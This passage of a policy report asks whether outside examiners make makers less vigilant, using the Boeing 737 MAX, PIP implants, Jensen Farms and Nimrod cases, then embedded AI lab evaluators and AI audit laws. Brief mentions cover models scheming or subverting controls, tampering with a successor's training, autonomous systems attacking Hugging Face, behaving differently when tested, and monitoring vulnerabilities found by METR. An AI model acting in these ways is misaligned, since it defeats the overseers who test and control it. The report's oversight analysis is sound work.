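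### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions.

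The FAA leaves much of its certification work to Boeing employees called authorized representatives, who check designs on the agency's behalf. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, although 90% felt comfortable raising it with their managers. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

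The staff found that Boeing had kept important facts from the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated when it shouldn't have, and considered the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives knew about it. The staff found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA, though the rules didn't require Boeing to.

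Boeing also played down how new the software was. At a meeting in 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed. In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The staff couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

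The US Department of Justice later alleged in a criminal charge that, in January 2017, a Boeing employee asked the FAA's pilot-training group to delete MCAS from its report too, because it operated "way outside the normal operating envelope". Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short. If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million to nearly $400 million in total.

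Boeing's own checking was poor. The company didn't repeat its failure analysis after the 2016 redesign, and the chief project engineer approved that redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. He said he had relied on Boeing's engineers, not on the FAA. In 2015, one of Boeing's authorized representatives had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in 2016 colleagues discounted similar concerns raised after a test flight. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed pressure over cost and schedule, faulty assumptions, concealment and weak oversight, but did not find that Boeing had expected the FAA to catch its mistakes.

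Boeing's behaviour after certification comes closer to crowding out. In August 2017, it discovered that a warning light meant to show when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet. It planned to fix the software in 2020, and an authorized representative consented. By the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. Boeing was still finding faults, but it was slow to fix and report them. Certification may have removed the urgency, though the cost of an earlier fix could also explain the delay.

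After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that the development of MCAS had involved "no process violation or non-compliance". The FAA's draft review also found no breach of its regulations. Boeing later told Congress that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about how pilots react, although its own simulator test had contradicted them in 2012. A company that treats the rules as the limit of its duty may do less than it would have done without them, but nobody knows what Boeing would have done without the FAA.

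The House staff also accused the FAA of regulatory capture, meaning that it had come to serve the industry it oversees. FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a late 2019 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

The FAA grounded the MAX after the second crash, so Boeing needed the agency's approval again. In February 2020, Boeing reported finding debris such as rags and tools in the fuel tanks and other spaces of about half the undelivered aircraft it had inspected. Losing approval may have made the company inspect more carefully, although it might have done so anyway with so many investigators watching.

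Boeing admitted in January 2021 that it had conspired to defraud the FAA's training group. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) lists the settlement terms as $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. In 2024, the government decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud programme. According to a Boeing financial filing, a new agreement in 2025 required the company to pay a second penalty of $243.6 million and another $444.5 million for the families, and to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

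The new agreement lets Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), a federal judge in Texas wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" but concluded that he had no power to stop the government from dropping the charge. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). Chiem (2026) reports in *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* that the families then asked the full court to review that decision.

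### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with low-grade industrial silicone instead of medical-grade silicone, the law firm Bristows explains in *Case Analysis* (2017). PIP did this for years before the French authorities found out in 2010. It could sell the implants across Europe because it had passed an assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a manufacturer appoints to carry out the checks EU law requires. PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system, meaning its procedures for making implants to the required standard.

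Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her PIP implants removed, argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud by checking delivery notes and invoices. The German courts referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the maker's business records. It must take all necessary steps only when there is evidence that a device may break the rules. That duty offers the least protection against skilful fraud, because a maker that hides its conduct well leaves no such evidence for a routine audit to find.

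PIP knew what it was putting into the implants, so trust in the certifier can't explain its conduct. Surgeons and patients may well have relied on the approval, but crowding out refers to a loss of vigilance by the developer.

PIP became insolvent, so Schmitt sued its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000 and any future losses. Victims of the jaw implants had likewise turned to DuPont, a company that could pay. The EU court left the certifier's liability to national law but said that notified bodies exist to protect patients. By then, TÜV Rheinland had had "a nightmare time in national courts", according to Medtech Insight's *European Court Weighs In On TÜV Rheinland PIP Case* (2017). Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but an appeal court in Paris found the certifier negligent in 2021.

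### Jensen Farms

In July 2011, an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a family-owned melon business in Colorado, a "superior" score of 96 out of 100. An auditor from the same auditing firm had rated the farm superior the year before. That summer, the farm's cantaloupes caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, which killed 30 people and made 146 ill in 28 states, according to Meat+Poultry's *Third party food safety audits under scrutiny*.

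The audit measured the farm against basic industry standards rather than the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on produce, as CIDRAP reported in *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012). The guidance wasn't binding, but agency officials said the farm could have prevented the outbreak by following it. The farm had recently started rinsing its melons in fresh water without adding anything to kill bacteria. Quality Assurance Magazine's *Jensen Farms Scored High on Private Audit Just Prior to Outbreak* reports that the auditor noted questionable methods but didn't deduct points for them.

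The auditor also found three "major" deficiencies, according to SEJ's *Inspectors Ignored FDA Guidance Before Listeria Outbreak, Report Finds*. A farm can have a fatal fault and still get a high total score. If wash water counts for only four of an audit's 100 points, a farm that fails that part completely can still score 96.

This case has the best evidence that a maker relied on its examiner. CIDRAP reports that the farm bought used equipment partly on the auditor's advice, and that the Food and Drug Administration later named it as a probable factor in the outbreak. The owners may have assumed that an expert had already considered whether it was suitable. An auditor who later grades the result of their own advice also has to judge that advice.

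Even so, relying on an auditor's advice is different from relaxing because of a high score. The farm might have bought the same equipment even without an audit. The Food and Drug Administration blamed "serious design flaws" and a "lack of awareness" of safety standards at the farm, and owners who knew little about the hazard had little vigilance for the audit to crowd out.

An auditing company's representative told congressional investigators that its audits were not meant to help clients improve their standards, according to Salon's *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance* (2012). Yet retailers often rely on such audits to decide whether food is safe. Food Safety News' *Congressional Probe Finds Many to Blame for Listeria Cantaloupe Outbreak* describes the farmers, the distributor, the auditing company and its subcontractor as blaming one another. Jensen Farms filed for bankruptcy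 in 2012, and victims also sued the distributor, the auditing company and retailers.

### The RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, fuel had touched something very hot in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire protection.

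The Nimrod had a safety case, which British rules had required for military aircraft since 2002. BAE Systems, the contractor responsible for the design, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an official review of the accident, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. He blamed "incompetence, complacency, and cynicism", and held both BAE Systems and QinetiQ partly responsible.

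The review found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that its work was complete. QinetiQ then supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports. The safety case was still unfinished when a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. According to extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that incident should have been a "wake up call", and the safety case was the best opportunity to catch design flaws that had lain dormant for years.

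Many of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. This complacency began before QinetiQ endorsed anything, though the endorsement may have prolonged it. The ministry's team had the most reason to feel reassured, since both the contractor and the adviser had apparently finished their work.

The Ministry of Defence accepted in 2007 that it should compensate the families. According to Haddon-Cave (2009), the government later adopted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review*, including a new independent authority for the safety of military aircraft. The review also called for safety cases to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*.

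### Which cases involve crowding out

One way to tell these explanations apart is to ask who knew about the danger before the disaster. If the maker stopped looking because it trusted the examiner, its records should contain little about the fault. If the maker committed fraud, it knew something that it hid from the examiner. A captured examiner may have had the relevant facts and approved the product anyway.

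| Case | The maker relied on the examiner | The maker hid what it knew | The examiner was weak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No direct evidence, though it was slow to fix a known fault after approval | Yes, Boeing admitted deceiving the training group | Yes, the FAA was underinformed and, according to House staff, captured |
| PIP implants | No | Yes, about the silicone | Yes, it had no general duty to examine the implants |
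| Jensen Farms | Partly, it followed the auditor's advice on equipment | No sign of it | Yes, it ignored official guidance and gave high marks despite major deficiencies |
| RAF Nimrod | Possibly, in the ministry's team | Yes, about unfinished work | Yes, the adviser hadn't read the reports |

The examiner was weak in all four cases, and in three of them the maker already had important information that the examiner lacked. Only Jensen Farms provides fairly direct evidence of reliance, and that evidence concerns a single purchase.

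This test isn't perfect, because vigilance includes fixing hazards as well as finding them. A company can know about a fault and leave it unfixed because the product has been approved. A warning in one engineer's email also doesn't mean that the managers who could have acted on it had read it. At Boeing, the authorized representatives worked for the maker and acted for the regulator, so when they kept quiet about the simulator test, the maker failed to report a hazard and part of the regulator's own examination failed too.

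### Why inquiries can't show how common it is

Inquiries study products that failed, so they can show that reliance, fraud or capture happens but not how often. Suppose that 1,000 products receive approval and that 200 of the makers rely too much on the examiner. If 3% of those makers' products fail and 0.5% of the other 800 do, there are six failures in the first group and four in the second. Inquiries would find excessive reliance in six of the ten failures, although only one maker in five relied too much.

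Suppose also that 3% of the 1,000 products would have failed if nobody had needed approval. Approval has then reduced the number of disasters from 30 to ten, though nobody holds an inquiry into the 20 it prevented. Reliance still does harm, since five of the six disasters among the careless makers would not have happened if those makers had been as careful as the rest.

Some of those 20 products would be safe because the examiner caught a fault, and others because the maker found the fault itself while preparing for approval. The second group shows crowding in, which the public rarely sees. The 737 MAX is an exception. Boeing gave MCAS more power in 2016 because the aircraft had to meet the FAA's requirements on how it behaves near a stall, when the wings begin to lose lift. The need for approval made Boeing work on a handling problem, and the public learned of this only because Boeing's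 solution was dangerous.

Hindsight adds another bias. The House committee's investigators received about 600,000 pages of records, and they knew which piece of software had failed before they started reading. A 2015 email with a question about a single sensor now stands out from similar emails about other systems, which turned out to be harmless. As at Grenfell, witnesses may also exaggerate how much they trusted the examiner.

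A better study would compare products that failed with similar approved products that didn't. Researchers could find out what share of melon farms with outbreaks had followed an auditor's advice instead of making their own checks, and compare it with the share among farms without outbreaks. If the share were 30% in both groups, following the advice would probably not explain the outbreaks. If it were 30% among farms with outbreaks and 5% among the rest, reliance on auditors would be a much more likely cause, although farms that rely on auditors may also differ in size, money and expertise.

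## Outside evaluation of frontier AI models in practice

Nobody seems to have made such a comparison for frontier AI models, and outside evaluation of them is still changing quickly. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested nearly finished models shortly before release. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work inside their companies. The published terms give these evaluators the right to report what they find, but no power to stop a release.

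### Testing shortly before release

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked OpenAI who had tested its o3 model before release. OpenAI named the British and American governments' AI safety institutes and three private groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Apollo looks for models that deceive their developers or work against them. OpenAI gave the testers early versions of o3 and the final launch candidates. OpenAI described their work as "an additional layer of validation", a much weaker role than licensing.

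Outside testers sometimes get little time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* describes METR's evaluation of o3 as rushed compared with its work on an earlier model. METR thought o3 could have scored higher if the testers had put more effort into drawing out its abilities. When testers fail to draw out a dangerous ability, their results look the same as if the model lacked it.

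METR's test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 was also limited. According to a summary published on 9 June (METR, 2026), METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, a remote connection to the model. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. The tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, as METR had wanted. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on trends in earlier models and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic.

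A test of this size also provides little evidence about rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous on one long task in 100, a set of 38 tasks would contain no such incident about 68% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through similar tests in the summer of 2026. METR (2026) lists an evaluation of it in a June progress report. Apollo Research compared it with other recent OpenAI models on strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend).

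### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help competitors or criminals, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions.

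Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have equipment and desks at Anthropic and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories the two agreed on beforehand, and it decides whether something falls into one of them.

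METR's earlier terms were weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and say which findings depended on them, so readers know which findings they can't fully check.

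METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public would probably not have learned of the difference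 if no outsider had read both versions.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group will examine a different part of OpenAI's safety work.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for publishing the results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.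 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the pilot's conditions in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

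| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Safety practices and risks, starting with the speed-up of AI research | Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence to publish what employees say |
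| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour during one very large training run, and probably the monitoring systems | OpenAI chose the training run and can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests | Can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

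OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assignments are narrow, only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time.

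### How labs and evaluators describe a clean result

Neither the labs nor the evaluators present these tests as certificates of safety. After evaluating o3, METR wrote that testing a model's abilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". Transluce says its assessment "cannot supplant" other forms of oversight. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) is the most explicit about who is responsible: "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

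The labs use similar language when they cite outside tests at a launch. OpenAI reports some outside findings in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In a general account of external testing, OpenAI says outside evaluations "supplement" its own. The outside evaluations of GPT-5 covered biological lab work, cyberattacks, deception and the ability to work alone for long periods.

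These disclaimers should make false reassurance less likely, but they may not prevent it. The certificate for Grenfell's cladding panels also had important qualifications, but the people relying on it didn't read them or didn't take them in. A manager who sees four respected names in a system card may be more reassured than the evaluators intended.

### What differs from drugs and buildings

A lab may keep training a model after evaluators have tested an early version, whereas an approved drug should contain the same substance as it did in the trial. The lab can also change the harness, the software that lets the model use tools and carry out long tasks. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A test of the model alone could therefore miss what users will be able to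 do with it a month later. The modified medical devices that Horvath studied raise the same problem, though their makers at least have to apply for a supplement.

Labs also use their models before releasing them. A drug company needs the Food and Drug Administration's permission before its first American trial in people, but an AI lab can use a new model to work on the lab's own code as soon as the model is good enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives an example of the risk of this early use, a model that tampers with its successor's training. In 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. Apollo argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

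Some evaluators now examine models during internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, whether or not they were about to release them. Transluce will also examine at least one internal model at OpenAI. It can't publish those results, so the public will have to rely on the board committee to act on them.

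An evaluator also needs the developer's help more than a building inspector does. Buck, a LessWrong user on the staff of the safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes between generating facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing existing evidence. He suspects that when the risks are greatest, most of the relevant facts will come from the company. An AI evaluator can see only what its contract allows. Regulators of drugs and devices also depend on makers' data, but the law requires makers to hand it over, and a patient's lawsuit can uncover documents that the regulator never saw.

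That gives evaluators a reason to avoid offending the lab. Buck agrees that the tension between candour and continued access is "pretty concerning", though Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with developers. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's public disagreement over the early warning threshold suggests that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, but one example can't show what it would do if the stakes for the company were higher.

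Some evaluators depend less on developers' money than others. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, and Transluce is not accepting payment from OpenAI. Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it, much as the polluting plants in Gujarat paid their auditors. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

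When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can test the model without the developer's permission. Buck's list of assessments includes one that the US government's institute made of the Chinese company DeepSeek. But outsiders can download a model only after its release, when the developer can no longer take it back.

There is also no agreed standard to test against. An inspector in Florida could check whether a builder had used the right connectors on a roof, but Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Unlike a wall panel in a furnace, a model can also recognise that it is being tested, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that this awareness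 affects how models behave.

### Have the labs become less vigilant?

The most direct evidence would be a record of how many hours and staff each lab devoted to a hazard before and after outsiders started testing for it. No lab appears to have published one. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, but nothing in NPR's report suggests that outside evaluators were taking over their work. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so his firing may also have made outside evaluation harder.

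Records of who found each fault first would also help. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own staff had evidently missed them. But nobody can tell whether the staff had become less vigilant without knowing how many other vulnerabilities they had found and how hard they had looked before METR began.

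A lab could let outsiders search for faults without seeing the lab's own list, then publish how far the two lists overlap. If the outsiders found ten faults and the lab already knew about eight of them, the lab was probably catching roughly 80% of faults of that kind. If that share later fell to 50% for hazards that outsiders test but stayed at 80% for the rest, crowding out would be a plausible explanation, though the outsiders might instead have become better at finding obscure faults.

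The influence of outside results on release decisions is just as hard to measure. METR called its evaluation of Mythos 5 preliminary and published it without saying how much weight Anthropic had given it. The same report could have gone to a lab that had already decided to launch or to one that was waiting for the results. Some of the clearest recent restraint by developers followed accidents rather than outside evaluations. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, after a wave of incidents with misbehaving models.

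### Which routes to crowding out are open

Because there is so little direct evidence, the terms of the arrangements are the best guide to where crowding out might occur. A lab could come to rely on outside evaluators for the hazards they specialise in. At OpenAI, METR will search a training run for bad behaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, which gives engineers who know this some reason to search less themselves.

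So far, though, most of the visible reliance has been by evaluators on labs. METR supported its conclusion about Mythos 5 partly with information from Anthropic, and Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's report to work from. The surveyor at Grenfell and the independent adviser on the Nimrod also relied on the people they were supposed to check. An evaluator who starts from the lab's findings is likely to miss the same faults the lab missed.

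For now, reduced liability is a weak route by which outside evaluation could make developers less vigilant. METR and Apollo are not government agencies, and a favourable report from them doesn't trigger preemption or a regulatory compliance defence. A lab could still tell a jury that inviting them to evaluate its models showed reasonable care. Reduced liability would matter much more under laws that gave legal protection to audited developers.

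Labs probably shift some effort toward whatever people measure. They already report results on tests of alignment (how far a model behaves as its developers intend), and Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Labs may also shift effort toward an outside test if they can predict it. METR can choose its own priorities within OpenAI's training run, which makes its searches harder to prepare for, but OpenAI chose which run METR would examine.

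Responsibility could also become less clear as more parties are involved. OpenAI has its own safety teams, four assessors and a board committee. The assessors have separate assignments, so each should know what to look for, but somebody still has to notice when two findings that look minor on their own are worrying together. In its statement, Anthropic says that it remains responsible as a company but doesn't name a person, whereas the teams of AI agents did better with a single safety lead.

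The loss of skill may be the most serious long-term danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, says that outside assessments "do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. But it also says that one of their functions is to supply extra expertise and staff, including by "increasing capacity during periods of intensive testing". A lab that hires outsiders for every busy period has less reason to employ enough testers of its own. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

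Such help doesn't always substitute for a lab's own work, however. A lab can't easily hire people with classified knowledge of weapons, so a government institute that tests for those dangers may be adding skills the lab would otherwise lack. OpenAI's researchers might also learn something from Goodfire's methods that they can use after the assessment ends.

### How evaluators can strengthen a lab's own safety team

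Outside review has already led to changes at Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the company's February report on the risks of automated research. The second version anticipated changes to the public report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make them. This is limited crowding in, because the company improved its reasoning or its explanation of it but may not have run any new tests.

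The vulnerabilities METR found in three weeks could have had a more practical effect. A security team that has just seen an outsider get past its defences has a good argument for more staff. It may also learn a method of attack to try on other systems, which would make its later searches more productive.

Expert reviewers can improve a lab's work even before they find anything, because the staff expect to be questioned. Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that this works best when staff learn, before forming a view, that they will be questioned. A review of a finished risk report comes too late to have this effect, because the lab has already committed to a conclusion. Evaluators who are present during training can ask questions while the staff are still deciding what to test.

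Outside evaluators can also support employees who disagree with their managers. Someone at Anthropic who thought that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold can now point out that METR considers it plausible. In the example at the start of this report, the engineer who wanted two more weeks could tell an embedded evaluator that nobody had tested the model on long tasks. The evaluator could then run the test or report publicly that it hadn't been done.

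This depends on employees being able to speak freely. Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. But if an OpenAI employee who isn't on the pre-approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list. Even so, an engineer worried about her managers' decision may keep quiet if she expects them to learn that she raised her concern.

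## Audits and liability in AI law and bills

METR, Apollo and the other evaluators get access through agreements that a lab can decline to renew. Some legislatures have started to make outside checks compulsory. How such a law affects a developer's vigilance depends largely on whether the outside reviewers judge the model or only check that the developer followed its own procedures, and on whether a good result protects the developer in a lawsuit. No AI law now in force in the United States or the European Union requires an outside body to approve a frontier model before release.

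### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July. Starting in January 2028, the law requires audits of companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not cover models that reach the same ability with less computing.

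The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company it covers to publish a safety framework, its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Once a year, an auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks, which include a duty to follow the framework it published. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. The auditor doesn't have to test any model, and the company can still release a model after a bad audit.

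The company writes the framework itself. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover but leaves most of the detail to the company, so the company can pass the audit with an undemanding framework. It also has a reason to promise little, because the state can fine it up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its framework and up to $3 million for later ones. A lab that stops testing on long tasks after two weeks risks a fine if it promised four weeks, but faces little risk if it promised only "appropriate testing".

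The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did. The Act bans payment that depends on the result and bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Passing the audit doesn't reduce liability. The Act doesn't let anyone sue over a breach of its rules, but it doesn't limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so an injured person can still sue under ordinary Illinois law. The developer can then offer a clean audit as evidence that it took care.

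The audit could also help the victim. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. If a report obtained in a lawsuit showed that the developer knew about a problem and didn't fix it, the developer would be in a worse position than if there had been no audit. This risk gives the developer a reason to fix what the auditor finds, but also to hire an auditor who writes little down.

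Another provision, similar to a safe harbor but much narrower, lets a developer satisfy the Act by meeting equivalent federal requirements that the state has recognised. This avoids duplicate work but gives the developer no defence against claims for damages. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the federal rules must include independent audits, a condition that similar provisions in California and New York lack.

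### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires audits. An early version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A large developer in California must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it can comply by disclosing that none were. Neither law provides a certification that a developer could use as a defence in court.

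The European Union's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider doesn't need approval before release, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

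Under a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They are excused if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also send the Commission a safety report on each of these models, but don't have to wait for its approval.

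Following the code helps a company show that it has complied with the AI Act, though under the code's own terms this isn't conclusive. Following the code also doesn't protect the company from claims for damages, because the EU's product liability directive gives compliance only limited weight. Of the laws in force, the EU's comes closest to requiring an outside examination of the model itself, and it doesn't offer lower liability in return.

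### Certification in exchange for protection

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have offered that exchange. Private organisations designated by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, its developer would have had an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. California did not enact the bill that year. Virginia has since passed a law on independent verification organisations, but the law imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

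Supporters of such a trade argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward, since developers that join must pay for the examination and reveal their secrets, while competitors that stay out do not. They also doubt that juries can work out what reasonable care means for a technology this new, and say expert certifiers could define it in advance and update the definition faster than a legislature can. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and favours a competitive market of verifiers.

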